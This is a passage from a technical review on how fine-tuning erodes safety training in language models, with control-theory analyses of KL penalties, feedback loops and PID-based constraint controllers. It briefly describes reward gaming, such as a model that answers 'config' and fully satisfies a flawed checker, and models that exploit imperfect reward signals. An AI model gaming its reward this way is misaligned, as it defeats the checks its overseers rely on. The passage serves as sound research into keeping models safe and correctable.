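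The driving force is positive when the training data resemble the model's desired replies more than its undesired ones. The rebound force depends only on the model's current replies. Its sums of squares measure how little those replies vary. The sum for desired replies is 1 if the model always gives the same one, and 0.1 if it gives ten equally often. Suppose $S$ is 0.9 and the undesired replies are spread evenly over ten tokens. The rebound force is then −0.89 with one fixed desired reply and −0.08, about a tenth as strong, with ten equally likely ones.

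In the formula, the driving force and the rebound force are parts of the same SFT gradient. The driving force comes from raising the probability of the tokens in the training data, and the rebound force comes from lowering the probability of the tokens that the model currently favours. The formula does not include the amount of pretraining data. If desired and undesired replies are equally narrow, the rebound force vanishes at $S = 0.5$, whatever the pretrained model's score was. Pretraining could still matter in the full formula for longer replies, which includes a term for how much training on one piece of text changes the model's scores on another.

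Huang and colleagues derive the full formula for small steps of SFT on limited data and assume that this influence of one text on another stays roughly stable during training. Because the forces are too complex to measure in a real language model, the researchers present their experiments as a test of the formula's qualitative predictions.

In these experiments, models learned a behaviour and were then trained on its opposite. Their scores quickly returned to where they had started, however long the first stage had lasted. This qualifies the idea that a behaviour is lost faster after harder training, since the return was quick even after short training. The reversal also worked in the other direction, as models that had learned to give harmful advice returned to normal after a few steps of training on good advice.

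In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues tested the prediction about narrowness. They taught models to refuse harmful requests with four sets of replies: one fixed sentence, ten similar sentences, natural replies, and natural replies rewritten in ten styles. Models trained on narrower sets reached lower safety scores and then lost safety faster in the second stage of training, even when that stage used ordinary instruction data unrelated to safety. Narrowness may also explain the lower final scores that Ji and colleagues found, if more training on positive reviews made the models' replies more alike. Huang and colleagues' result suggests that training on varied examples of a behaviour makes it last longer.

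### Safety drift in ordinary fine-tuning

Most developers train a model on their own domain, not on the opposite of what it learned before, but this can still make the model less safe. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train three models on four ordinary datasets in turn, covering general instructions, school mathematics, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. They measured the share of harmful requests each model answered.

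Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 2.1% of them and LLaMA-3.1-8B answered 3.2%. Averaged over the four stages, these shares rose to 36.7% and 44.2%. The average for the third model, Qwen3-4B, was 16.6%. The size of the effect was hard to predict because it varied so much between stages. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, the standard deviation was 22.5 percentage points, about half the average.

In *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model on harmful replies and another on safety data. The change in each copy's weights gave them an unsafe direction and a safe direction. They then trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 ordinary instruction examples and measured how far its weights moved along each direction.

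The weights moved steadily in the unsafe direction and hardly at all along the safe one. As the distance along the unsafe direction grew from 0 to 6.0, the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model tolerates some drift but loses its safety quickly once it leaves a limited safe region.

These measurements do not show that the movement caused the loss. Some of the movement may also have little to do with harm. Wang and colleagues used SFT to find the unsafe direction and DPO to find the safe one, so the unsafe direction may include changes that any SFT would produce.

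### The fourth-power law

Geometrically, drift towards unsafe behaviour is surprising. If safety depended on 100 directions among a billion weights, a random change to the weights would have only about one ten-millionth of its squared length in those directions, so training on an unrelated task should hardly affect safety. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, attribute the damage to changes in the direction of the weight updates during training.

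Their argument has three conditions:

1. Safety depends strongly on a small number of directions in the weights. They identify these with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a model's output changes when its weights move in each direction.
2. At the start, the gradient of the new task has almost no component in the sensitive directions.
3. As the weights move, the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions, because the loss surface of the new task is curved.

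A model with two weights shows how this works. Let $x$ affect the new task and $y$ affect safety, and let the training loss be $-x - cxy$. At the starting point, $x = y = 0$, the gradient lies entirely along $x$. As training raises $x$, the second term begins to push $y$ as well. After a short time $t$,

$$x \approx t, \qquad y \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c\,t^2$$

Near the starting point, the loss of safety grows with the square of the displacement. If it is $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda y^2$, it equals

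$$\tfrac{1}{8}\,\lambda\, c^2\, t^4$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16. A loss of 0.001 nats after 100 steps would become 0.016 after 200 steps and 0.256 after 400, so a developer who stopped checking early could miss the increase.

Springer and colleagues prove that the loss grows at least this fast early in training if the loss surface is smooth, the training steps are infinitely small and the starting model is already optimal for the safety skill. They state that a weaker version of the last assumption is enough. The law also holds only for part of the training, while the weights are close to the starting point, and only if any initial overlap with the sensitive directions is small enough for the curvature to outweigh it. If the overlap is large, the loss begins to grow with $t^2$ instead.

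They describe the loss of safety as inevitable, but this is true only when all three conditions hold. Their experiments support the first condition, because a few directions dominated the Fisher matrix in the models they tested. The curvature in the third condition would take too much computation to calculate for models of this size. The main experiments compare finished models and do not track the loss of safety over training time, so the fourth power is derived, not measured.

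They measured an overlap score that combines the Fisher matrix with a model's total change in weights. When they trained all the weights, datasets of bad medical or financial advice gave scores similar to those of openly harmful data, and most ordinary datasets gave lower scores. With LoRA, the score showed no clear relation to harmfulness. Because the score depends on the finished change in weights, a developer can use it as a warning before safety testing but not before training.

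Wang and colleagues' results fit the law only in part. In both, the loss is slow at first and then rapid. Under the law, it speeds up because the weights move into the sensitive directions faster and faster, but in Wang and colleagues' run the movement had already slowed when safety collapsed. Their unsafe direction may not match the directions in the theorem, but a limited safe region describes that run better than accelerating drift.

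### Restoring force or ordinary forgetting

A fine-tuned model stays as it is until someone trains it again, unlike a stretched spring, which contracts when released. A restoring force could therefore appear only during later training, when ordinary forgetting also happens. Both would make the model lose the fine-tuned behaviour. However, a restoring force should move the model back towards its pretrained behaviour even when the new data do not favour that behaviour, whereas forgetting can shift it towards whatever behaviour the new data favour.

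Bach and colleagues came closest to testing this. They trained aligned models on different selections of 3,000 ordinary examples, then measured the resulting models' KL divergence from both the pretrained model and the aligned one. The examples with the largest gradients reduced safety the most. Training on them left Qwen with a divergence of 0.14 from the pretrained model and 0.25 from the aligned one, compared with 0.18 and 0.17 after training on examples with moderate gradients. The pattern was the same for LLaMA.

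A restoring force would produce this result, but the comparison doesn't include the aligned model's distance from the pretrained model before training, so it is unclear whether any of the models moved back or some just moved away less than others. The large-gradient examples were also mostly questions with short answers, while an aligned model usually gives longer ones. Learning to answer briefly could by itself make a model more like its pretrained version.

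Bach and colleagues also checked whether the gradients pointed from the aligned weights back toward the pretrained ones, looking only at the weights that alignment had changed most. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the values ranged from −0.03 to 0.28 in the final layer and were close to zero in the middle layers. They were only slightly higher for examples with large gradients than for those with moderate ones. This is weak support for a pull straight back to the pretrained weights, although a model could return to its old behaviour without its weights moving in that direction.

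A better test would apply the same fine-tuning to models that had seen different amounts of pretraining text but learned new tasks equally fast, then train them all on neutral text. If the models with more pretraining moved further back towards their own pretrained behaviour, ordinary forgetting would be a poor explanation. The TinyLlama experiment varied the amount of pretraining, but it did not match the models' learning speeds, and its second stage trained them towards the opposite behaviour instead of using neutral text.

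An ideal spring that has returned to its resting length also keeps no trace of having been stretched. Huang and colleagues tested for such a trace in Gemma-2-2B. They taught the model a behaviour, reversed it until the score was back at its original level, and then measured the average log-probability per token that the model gave to the first-stage replies. The table gives averages over three runs.

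| First-stage behaviour | Original model | After 128 first-stage steps and reversal | After 1,024 first-stage steps and reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | −2.990 | −2.882 | −2.863 |
| Negative film reviews | −3.037 | −2.919 | −2.902 |
| Safe replies | −1.380 | −1.148 | −1.044 |
| Harmful advice | −2.326 | −2.164 | −2.143 |

The values never returned to those of the original model. After the longer first stage, the typical token in safe replies remained about 40% more likely than at the start. Part of the rise may come from the reversal, which also trained the model on film reviews or on answers to similar questions. The further rise after a longer first stage is better evidence that the first stage left a trace, and it is fairly large for safe replies.

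The trace also affected later learning. When Huang and colleagues retrained the reversed models on the first behaviour, those with a longer first stage relearned it faster, although all started from about the same score. The same was true of harmful behaviour, so a model that behaves normally after corrective training may still need only a few training steps to relapse.

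## Control theory as a model of the trade-off

A feedback controller measures how far a system is from where it should be and applies a correction. Control theory, the branch of engineering that studies such controllers, has exact results about corrections that are too strong. These results might explain why a model that responds strongly to instructions becomes unsteady. A few apply exactly to language models under narrow assumptions, but many of the comparisons are loose.

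### The parts of a feedback loop

In a heating system that keeps a room at 20°C, the target temperature is the set-point, the thermometer is the sensor, and the error is the set-point minus the reading. The controller turns the heater up when the error is positive and down when it is negative. The gain is the size of this correction per degree of error. An open window is a disturbance, an outside influence that changes the temperature. The thermometer registers changes after a delay because heat takes time to reach it.

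In *Feedback for physicists*, Bechhoefer (2005) explains that a high gain makes the system follow a changing set-point quickly and resist disturbances. But it also makes the temperature noisier, because the controller responds to random errors in the reading just as it does to real changes in temperature.

A heater can also run without a sensor, for example on a timer. This is open-loop control, which *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) defines as a fixed sequence of actions that doesn't depend on the observed state. Closed-loop control uses observations to choose actions. Bechhoefer recommends combining the two, with planned actions for changes the engineer knows about in advance and feedback for unknown disturbances.

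### A loop that removes a fraction of the error

In the simplest loop, the controller removes a fraction $K$ of the error at each step. If $x_t$ is the controlled quantity at step $t$, $r$ is the set-point and $e_t = r - x_t$ is the error, then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + K e_t, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e_{t+1} = (1-K)\,e_t$$

After $n$ steps, the error is $(1-K)^n$ times its starting value. The error shrinks to zero only if $K$ is between 0 and 2. The table shows how an error that starts at 10 changes.

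| Gain K | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.3 | 0.6 |
| 2.2 | 10 | −12 | 14.4 | −17.3 | 20.7 |

A gain of 1 removes the whole error in one step. Above 1, the controller overshoots and the error changes sign at every step. Above 2, each overshoot is larger than the last.

Delay lowers these limits. If the measurement is one step late, the controller corrects the previous error, so $e_{t+1} = e_t - K e_{t-1}$. The loop now settles only if $K$ is below 1, and it overshoots at any gain above 1/4. At $K = 1$, an error that has stood at 10 for two steps goes through 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and 10, and repeats this cycle forever, because the controller keeps correcting errors that are already gone. The limit falls to about 0.62 when the measurement is two steps late, and to 0.15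 when it is ten steps late. Bechhoefer derives a similar limit for a system that changes continuously, and argues that almost every physical system has some delay.

Now suppose that the measurement is on time but noisy, with an independent random error of variance $\sigma^2$ in each reading. The controller adds $K$ times this noise to the system. Once the loop has settled, the variance $V$ of the error is the same before and after each step, which gives

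$$V = (1-K)^2 V + K^2\sigma^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad V = \frac{K\sigma^2}{2-K}$$

| Gain K | Steps until less than 10% of an initial error remains | Steady error variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 11 | 0.11σ² |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.33σ² |
| 1 | 1 | σ² |
| 1.5 | 4 | 3σ² |

Raising the gain from 0.2 to 1 makes the loop eleven times as fast and its error variance nine times as large. This trade-off between speed and steadiness exists only up to a gain of 1. A gain of 1.5 is as slow as a gain of 0.5 and has nine times the error variance, so an engineer can lower it to 0.5 without slowing the loop.

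A very low gain isn't always steady either. If a random disturbance of variance $\delta^2$ also moves the system at each step, the steady variance is

$$V = \frac{K^2\sigma^2 + \delta^2}{K(2-K)}$$

With both variances equal to 1, this is 2.9 at $K = 0.2$ and 2.0 at $K = 1$. The lowest value, 1.6, is at a gain of about 0.62. As the gain approaches zero, the variance grows without limit, because nothing removes the accumulated disturbances.

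### Sensitivity and the waterbed effect

Engineers also sort disturbances and noise by frequency, or how quickly they alternate. The loop gain $L$ is the combined response of the controller and the system at a given frequency. Two functions of it describe the closed loop:

$$S = \frac{1}{1+L}, \qquad T = \frac{L}{1+L}, \qquad S + T = 1$$

The sensitivity $S$ is the factor that multiplies a disturbance in the output. The complementary sensitivity $T$ is the factor that multiplies set-point changes and sensor noise. If the loop gain $L$ is 9 for slow changes, the output contains 10% of a slow disturbance and 90% of slow noise. Because $S$ and $T$ sum to one, no controller can make both small at the same frequency. Engineers usually choose high gain at low frequencies, where disturbances tend to be larger, and low gain at high frequencies, where noise tends to dominate.

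There is a further limit across frequencies. In many systems, the sensitivity satisfies Bode's integral,

$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(\omega)|\,d\omega = 0$$

where $\omega$ is the frequency. The logarithm is negative where the loop suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so suppression at some frequencies requires amplification at others. Engineers call this the waterbed effect, because pushing a waterbed down in one place makes it rise elsewhere.

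The integral has a version for systems that change in steps, so the simple loop shows the effect. The loop completely removes a constant shift in the output, but it amplifies a shift that changes sign at every step by a factor of $2/(2-K)$, which is 1.11 at a gain of 0.2, 2 at a gain of 1 and 4 at a gain of 1.5. With a gain of 1, the correction for each shift arrives one step late, when the shift has already reversed, so it adds to the new shift and doubles the swing. For every gain between 0 and 2, the average of $\ln|S|$ over all frequencies is zero.

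*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) gives the conditions under which the integral theorem holds. The system must be linear, so that doubling the input doubles the output, and time-invariant, so that its rules don't change over time. It must also be stable without feedback, and its loop gain must fall off fast enough at high frequencies (formally, it needs at least two more poles than zeros). If the system is unstable without feedback, amplification outweighs suppression. The waterbed effect is not universal even among linear systems. In one of the paper's examples, the loop gain falls off more slowly than the theorem requires and the integral is $-\pi/2$, so suppression outweighs amplification.

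### Fine-tuning as a feedback loop

Gradient descent, the basic method for training a model, can be exactly the simple loop described above. Suppose that the loss depends on a single weight $w$ and equals $\tfrac{1}{2}h(w-w^*)^2$, where $w^*$ is the best value and $h$ is the curvature. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta h\,(w^* - w_t)$$

The set-point is the optimal weight $w^*$, and the gain is $\eta h$, the learning rate times the curvature of the loss, so training diverges if the learning rate exceeds $2/h$. The random choice of examples for each step acts as sensor noise. With many weights, the direction with the greatest curvature sets the highest usable learning rate. This can all be proved for a quadratic loss and plain gradient descent, but a language model's loss is more complicated, and developers usually train with optimisers that rescale each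 step.

The KL penalty also has an exact counterpart in a simple case. Describe one behaviour by a number $x$, and suppose that the reward is $-\tfrac{a}{2}(x-r)^2$ and the penalty is $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(x-x_{\mathrm{ref}})^2$, where $r$ is the best-rewarded behaviour and $x_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is that of the reference model. The best compromise is

$$x = \frac{L}{1+L}\,r + \frac{1}{1+L}\,x_{\mathrm{ref}}, \qquad L = \frac{a}{\beta}$$

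The two fractions are $T$ and $S$, and a smaller $\beta$ acts as a higher loop gain. With a loop gain of $L = 9$, the model moves nine tenths of the way to the rewarded behaviour. Any increase in its response to the reward reduces its closeness to the reference model by the same amount.

However, both fractions concern the one quantity that the loop controls, whereas the stability of a language model concerns behaviour that nobody meant to change. A system with several inputs and outputs is therefore a better comparison. Bechhoefer gives the example of a shower in which the hot and cold taps each affect both the temperature and the flow. A similar system with one tap and one output would be stable at any positive gain, but the shower can become unstable when the gain is too high. Shared weights connect a model's behaviours in a similar way. The product of gradients $g_A \cdot g_B$, introduced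 earlier, measures one such connection for one small step. To analyse a model in this way, a researcher would need to measure these connections for every behaviour of interest and track how they change during training.

Much of the damage from fine-tuning also looks more like sensor error than overshooting. If the sensor in the simple loop always reads $b$ too high, the loop settles at $r - b$ whatever the gain, and the measured error is zero. Similarly, the model that replied "config" to a request for an explanation satisfied the checker completely. In control terms, Yoon and colleagues got better results by repairing the sensor (CALIF's changed reward) than by lowering the gain (a stronger KL penalty).

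*When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov et al., 2026) surveys the links between control theory and language models. Engineers use language models to help design controllers, control methods can steer a model through its prompts, weights or internal activations, and some researchers analyse the model itself as a dynamical system. The survey describes RLHF as a control loop in which the model is the system, human feedback is the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller. This description fits a project in which people keep rating new replies. In a typical training run, however, the sensor is a reward model trained beforehand on people's comparisons of replies. If the policy moves towards replies unlike any that people compared, the reward model may score them wrongly without anyone noticing.

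Vernade and colleagues also explain that control engineers usually try to reach a target state where the cost is zero, while reinforcement learning maximises a reward. The KL penalty gives reinforcement learning a target as well, the ideal policy $\pi_\star$ derived earlier.

Control theorists often prove stability with a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance that is zero at the target, positive elsewhere and never increases as the system runs. For the simple loop, the squared error is such a function when $K$ is between 0 and 2. For penalised training, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\star)$ can serve as one, because the earlier formula for the objective implies that any step that raises the objective also brings the policy closer to $\pi_\star$. This does not guarantee that $\pi_\star$ is a good policy, since under a poor reward $\pi_\star$ may itself output "config".

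| Control term | Counterpart in fine-tuning | Kind of match |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Learning rate times curvature | Theorem for a quadratic loss |
| Delay | Gradients computed from older weights | Theorem for a quadratic loss |
| Sensor noise | Random choice of training examples | Theorem for a quadratic loss and independent noise |
| S and T | Closeness to the reference model and to the rewarded behaviour | Theorem for one behaviour with a quadratic reward and penalty |
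| Biased sensor | A reward that omits part of the request | Measured likeness |
| Disturbance | Later training on other data | Figure of speech |
| Waterbed effect | Loss of unrelated abilities | Figure of speech |

Later training is a poor match for a disturbance in control theory, where the controller keeps working while disturbances occur. When a developer finishes safety training and moves on to legal data, often nothing in the new training measures and corrects safety. Training methods that adjust $\beta$ in response to the measured KL divergence are an exception, since engineers designed them as feedback loops.

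The waterbed comparison fails because fine-tuning is neither linear nor time-invariant, and because Bode's integral applies to the frequencies of a disturbance, not to different abilities. There is also evidence that developers can reduce the total loss, not just move it from one ability to another. Riemer and colleagues removed most of the forgetting with no loss of learning, though abilities they did not test could have got worse.

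### Instruction following as a feedback loop

Generating a single reply is closer to open-loop than to closed-loop control, because usually nobody checks the reply against the instruction until it is complete. The model does process its own partial reply as it writes, so it may correct some mistakes. But a strong response to a prompt doesn't by itself create a feedback loop that could overshoot or oscillate.

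A user can close the loop by reading the reply and asking for changes. Suppose the user wants 100 words and the model writes 180. The user asks for a shorter reply and gets 60 words, then asks for a longer one and gets 120, then asks for a shorter one again and gets 90. The errors are −80, 40, −20 and 10, so this model behaves like the simple loop with a gain of 1.5. If every correction had the same gain, the results above would apply exactly.

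For most instructions, though, set-point, error and gain are figures of speech. "Be more tactful" doesn't specify a quantity, and many different replies would satisfy it. Even a numerical target such as 100 words is only part of what the user wants. The gain may also change from one turn to the next, because the model's input includes the whole conversation. An experimenter could test the comparison by asking for corrections of different sizes and checking whether the replies change in proportion.

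Treating conversation as a disturbance has more support, since Li and colleagues found that a model gradually stopped following its system prompt. Their remedy was to repeat the prompt at set intervals, which is open-loop control. A closed-loop version would probe the model and repeat the prompt only when its score fell. Ding and colleagues' coding sessions fit the comparison less well, because uncorrected disturbances should accumulate, whereas the drift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly.

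### A model that learns from its own output

*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) describes a real feedback loop that becomes unstable. In test-time training, a model keeps updating some of its weights on the text it is processing, which can help it retain information from long documents. If the model also writes that text, each update changes the model that will write the next piece.

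Each run covered 128K tokens, where K means 1,024. The model first processed 8K tokens from a real book, then generated 105 chunks of 1K tokens and updated its weights after each one. At 15 points during generation, the experimenters tested how well it predicted later passages from the same book, then restored its earlier state so that the test could not affect the run. A control model also generated text and kept it in its context, but discarded the updates.

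Luo and colleagues measured the increase in prediction loss from the first test to the last, and subtracted the increase in the control. The extra loss was 3.01 nats for a 125M model, 6.00 for a 760M model and 0.40 for a 3B model. An extra loss of 3.01 nats divides the probability a model gives to a typical token of real text by about 20. By the end, the 125M model's text was almost entirely repeated phrases.

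To test whether feedback was the cause, they had a frozen copy of the original model write all the text while a second copy trained on it. The second copy made the same number of updates as before, but these no longer affected the text it trained on next. This removed 98.3% of the extra loss for the 125M model and 98.8% for the 760M model, so generated text alone did little harm. The weights of the 125M model nevertheless moved further than they had in the closed loop.

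The loop had several features that control theory would predict:

- **Accumulation:** The closed loop and the control stayed close for roughly the first 16K tokens, and the damage appeared only after many more updates.
- **Gain:** When they trained Qwen3-4B in the same way, the extra loss was 1.23 nats at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and indistinguishable from zero at 10⁻⁵. The lower rate may have delayed the damage instead of preventing it.
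- **Outside information:** Replacing 11 of the 105 generated chunks with evenly spaced real text left 37% of the harm, and replacing 33 left about 6%. When the same 33 chunks came in bursts, about 60% remained, because the model learned from up to 12 of its own chunks in a row instead of at most three.

The simple linear loop doesn't describe all the results. In a further experiment, other copies of the model learned from passages saved at different points in the runs. Learning from the latest passages raised the loss on real text by an average of 0.75 nats, but the median increase was only 0.006. All the large increases came from four of the 24 source texts. A few runs apparently crossed into severe failure, while most remained usable.

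These results seem to conflict with those of Chen and colleagues, whose models forgot less when they trained on their own replies. The difference is probably that Chen and colleagues rewarded correct replies or removed incorrect ones, so each round of training included information from outside the model, whereas Luo and colleagues' models learned from everything they wrote. A single update made the model better at predicting the chunk it had just written, which is what the training loss measured, but on average worse at predicting the next real passage.

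Their remedy, called Settlement, adds a sensor outside the loop. It tests each proposed update on independent real text and keeps the update only if the model predicts that text at least as well as before. With Settlement, the final loss was within 0.07 nats of the control for both the 125M and the 760M model. On generated text, it accepted only 22 of 936 updates for the 125M model and 18 of 312 for the 760M model, so it nearly switched learning off. On a run using only real text, it accepted 89 of 113 updates and kept the benefit of learning.

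### The case for continuing correction

Some people who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, use control theory to argue that continuing correction matters more than a perfect start for a model that keeps learning after its release. They compare the problem to a flight to Mars. No launch is precise enough to reach the planet without further steering, because small errors from turbulence and uneven thrust grow over the distance, so engineers measure and correct the spacecraft's course along the way. Feedback can also work without a detailed model of the system. For example, a thermostat can regulate a room's temperature even though nobody has calculated the room's air currents.

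Suppose each update in the simple loop moves a model's behaviour by a random amount with a variance of 1. Without correction, the typical error after 100 updates is 10, even if the starting model was perfect. With an accurate sensor and a gain of 0.2, the typical error stays at about 1.7, and the loop reduces a starting error of 10 to less than 1 within 11 updates.

Critics answer that no such sensor exists. An engineer can measure a temperature or a course, but nobody can reliably measure how far a model is from having good values, or even define the set-point precisely. With such a measure, the critics add, developers could follow its gradient and would hardly need control theory. The sensor's errors also limit how accurate the controller can be. If the sensor in the example has a constant bias of 3, the loop holds the model 3 away from the target, which is the typical error after nine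 updates with no correction.

The point about gradients is weak, because repeatedly measuring an error and following its gradient is itself a feedback loop. The point about the sensor is much stronger. The best reply to it is that a controller can be useful without a complete definition of good values, as long as its measurement detects serious deviations, has limited errors and stays independent of the process it checks. In Settlement, for example, checking how well the model could predict a book prevented nearly all the damage, even though this ability is a very incomplete measure of a good model. But Luo and colleagues checked for the same kind of damage that they later measured. A model could acquire worse values and still predict books well, and their check would miss the change.

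Delay matters here too, because a model that learns quickly could change a great deal between evaluations. Developers could avoid this by pausing the model after each round of learning until they have tested and corrected it, though this would slow progress.

In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that much alignment research reports what happened with particular models and can't guarantee what will happen elsewhere, while control theory has methods for proving such guarantees. Perrier also proposes a map of ten layers, from hardware to society, to show where different controls act and how they might interfere with one another.

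A worked example joins two of these layers, training and behaviour. The weights $w_t$ change through a chosen update $u_t$ and random noise $\xi_t$, and a measured behaviour $y_t$, such as a toxicity score, depends on the weights and further noise $v_t$:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - u_t + \xi_t, \qquad y_t = c^\top w_t + v_t$$

A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy readings, estimates the weights from the behaviour. The controller chooses the update with the lowest expected penalty, which depends on both the distance from the target and the size of the update. This combination of filter and controller is provably optimal for a linear system with normally distributed noise.

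The guarantee requires knowing both the target and $c$, the vector that maps weights to behaviour. In a real language model, the relation between weights and behaviour is not linear, and finding it is a large part of the problem. Perrier offers no experiment showing that the linear approximation is close enough to be useful.

Perrier responds to the objection that language models are too complex for such methods by arguing that robust control tolerates errors in the model of a system, and that approximate models can still give useful limits. Another objection is that models tend to exploit flawed objectives. Perrier replies that every optimisation-based method has this problem, and that engineers can at least use control theory to plan for the worst case. Both answers are reasonable, but planning for the worst case requires a limit on how bad it can be. If an engineer knows that a sensor's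 bias is at most 3, the simple loop can keep the error caused by that bias within 3. Developers don't have a comparable limit for a reward model.

A controller must also push in the right direction, and De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, found that this direction can vary between models. They trained models to judge whether claims were true, giving less weight to false claims with a particular framing, such as an appeal to authority. They wanted the models to accept more of these false claims without a change in overall accuracy. "Stability regime" is their term for a range of training settings that achieves both.

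De Lima and colleagues found such a range for Llama-3.1-8B. The model's average probability of accepting false claims in the chosen framing rose by up to 0.053, while its accuracy changed by at most 0.015. For Mistral-7B, reducing the same weight made the model less likely to accept false claims, so a controller designed for Llama would increase Mistral's error with every correction. The result shows that a developer would have to measure the direction of the effect for each model, although the researchers did not build a controller or set out to test control theory.

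In one study, the results showed that a loop outside a model can magnify a small change in its behaviour. Each model judged 100 claims in a row, and whenever it accepted one, the next claim was similar. The model trained on appeals to authority scored 19.1 points worse in total than a baseline model. When the next claim was random, the gap shrank to 4.5 points, although the weights were the same in both tests. The rules of the test contributed to the larger gap, since a model that accepted a false claim was always given another false one next.

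## Methods that limit or correct drift during training

Some training methods are feedback controllers that measure how a model is changing and adjust the training in response. Others use adjustments planned in advance and take no measurements during training. In both cases, developers can correct only the kinds of drift they chose to measure or plan for.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

With a fixed β, a developer sets how strongly training penalises moving away from the reference model, but learns only afterwards how far the model went. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that this made their runs hard to compare, because models with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended up at quite different KL divergences from the reference model. In some experiments they therefore chose a target KL divergence and used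 a controller to adjust β to reach it.

If $D_t$ is the measured divergence and $D^*$ the target, the controller computes a relative error, clips it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and changes β in proportion:

$$e_t = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{D_t - D^*}{D^*},\; -0.2,\; 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + K e_t)$$

Ziegler and colleagues set $K$ to 0.1. When the divergence is twice the target, the relative error is 1, and the clip reduces it to 0.2, so β rises by 2% per update. At that rate, β doubles in about 35 updates and grows tenfold in about 116.

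This slowness protects the run from noise. The controller estimates the divergence from a limited batch of replies, so a few unusual ones can distort the estimate. Because of the clip, an estimate of ten times the target changes β no more than an estimate 20% above the target. Random errors in both directions largely cancel over many updates.

However, the controller adjusts β too slowly to stop a fast change. If a model starts to exploit a flaw in the reward and its divergence triples within ten updates, β will have risen by at most 22%. The runs on writing style used about 1,950 batches, so 35 updates are a small part of a run, but a model may learn an unwanted behaviour in fewer.

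The target is also a set-point rather than an upper limit, so when the divergence is below it, β falls by up to 2% per update, which lets the model move further. One experiment had a target of 8 nats for continuations of 24 tokens, or a third of a nat per token. In that experiment, the controller would lower β even if the model had learned the task after moving only 4 nats.

Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, adopted the adaptive rule in an open library for training language models. In their test on film reviews, models trained without a KL penalty easily scored a high reward for positive text, but the text became less natural.

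### Why such controllers can oscillate

Ziegler and colleagues call their controller proportional because each change in β is proportional to the clipped error. However, each update multiplies the previous value, so β depends on all past errors. In control theory, a correction that depends on accumulated error is called integral control, and this rule is approximately integral control of the logarithm of β.

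Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, examined the weakness of integral control in a related problem. They trained simulated robots to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a cost, such as contact with hazards, below a limit. The standard method multiplies the cost by a weight λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts the result from the reward. It raises λ while the cost is above the limit and lowers λ while the cost is below it.

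Such a loop tends to overshoot. The multiplier λ rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The penalty is then too strong, so the cost keeps falling, and λ comes down only after the cost has been below the limit for some time. In one of their runs, the cost and λ oscillated throughout training, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind.

Stooke and colleagues added two terms. With $e$ as the cost minus its limit, the multiplier becomes

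$$\lambda = k_P\, e + k_I \int e \, dt + k_D \frac{de}{dt}$$

The proportional term responds to the current error, the integral term to the accumulated error, and the derivative term to how the error is changing. Engineers call the combination PID control.

A simple model shows what each term does. Suppose that learning from the reward pushes the cost up at a constant rate $c$ and the multiplier pushes it down at a rate λ, so that $de/dt = c - \lambda$. Substituting the formula for λ and differentiating once gives

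$$(1 + k_D)\,\frac{d^2e}{dt^2} + k_P\,\frac{de}{dt} + k_I\, e = 0$$

This is the equation of a weight on a spring. The integral gain acts as the spring, the proportional gain as friction, and the derivative gain as extra mass. The table shows, for $k_I = 1$, what happens to an error that starts at 10 and is not yet changing.

| Proportional gain | Derivative gain | Behaviour of the error |
|---|---|---|
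| 0 | 0 | Swings between 10 and −10 forever |
| 1 | 0 | Overshoots to −1.6, then settles |
| 2 | 0 | Settles without overshooting |
| 2 | 3 | Overshoots to −1.6 again and settles more slowly |

In the robot experiments, too, the added terms damped the oscillations and greatly reduced violations of the limit. A derivative term can also do harm. It may slow the loop, as in the last row, and it magnifies noise, because the difference between two noisy readings is noisier than either. Stooke and colleagues warn that this term "may be prone to instability".

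Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* that these controllers need careful tuning. They call PID multipliers "highly sensitive to the chosen gains", a criticism that covers all three gains, and say that good settings rarely carry over from one task to another. Their method keeps a running estimate of the outside influences on the cost and cancels them. It also starts with a loose limit and tightens it gradually, because a large initial error would otherwise cause a violent correction. They report up to 74% fewer violations, but that is their best case, and they criticised PID multipliers while proposing a replacement.

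In *Pixelis*, Zhou (2026) used PID control to adjust the KL penalty of a vision-language agent that reasons about images and videos, so that the average divergence per token stayed near 0.15.

### Watching for a lopsided reward

A single KL figure can't show which aspect of the replies is changing. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (Umer, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) introduces GPRL, a method that monitors for one common failure, in which a model earns more reward by improving one quality at the expense of the others.

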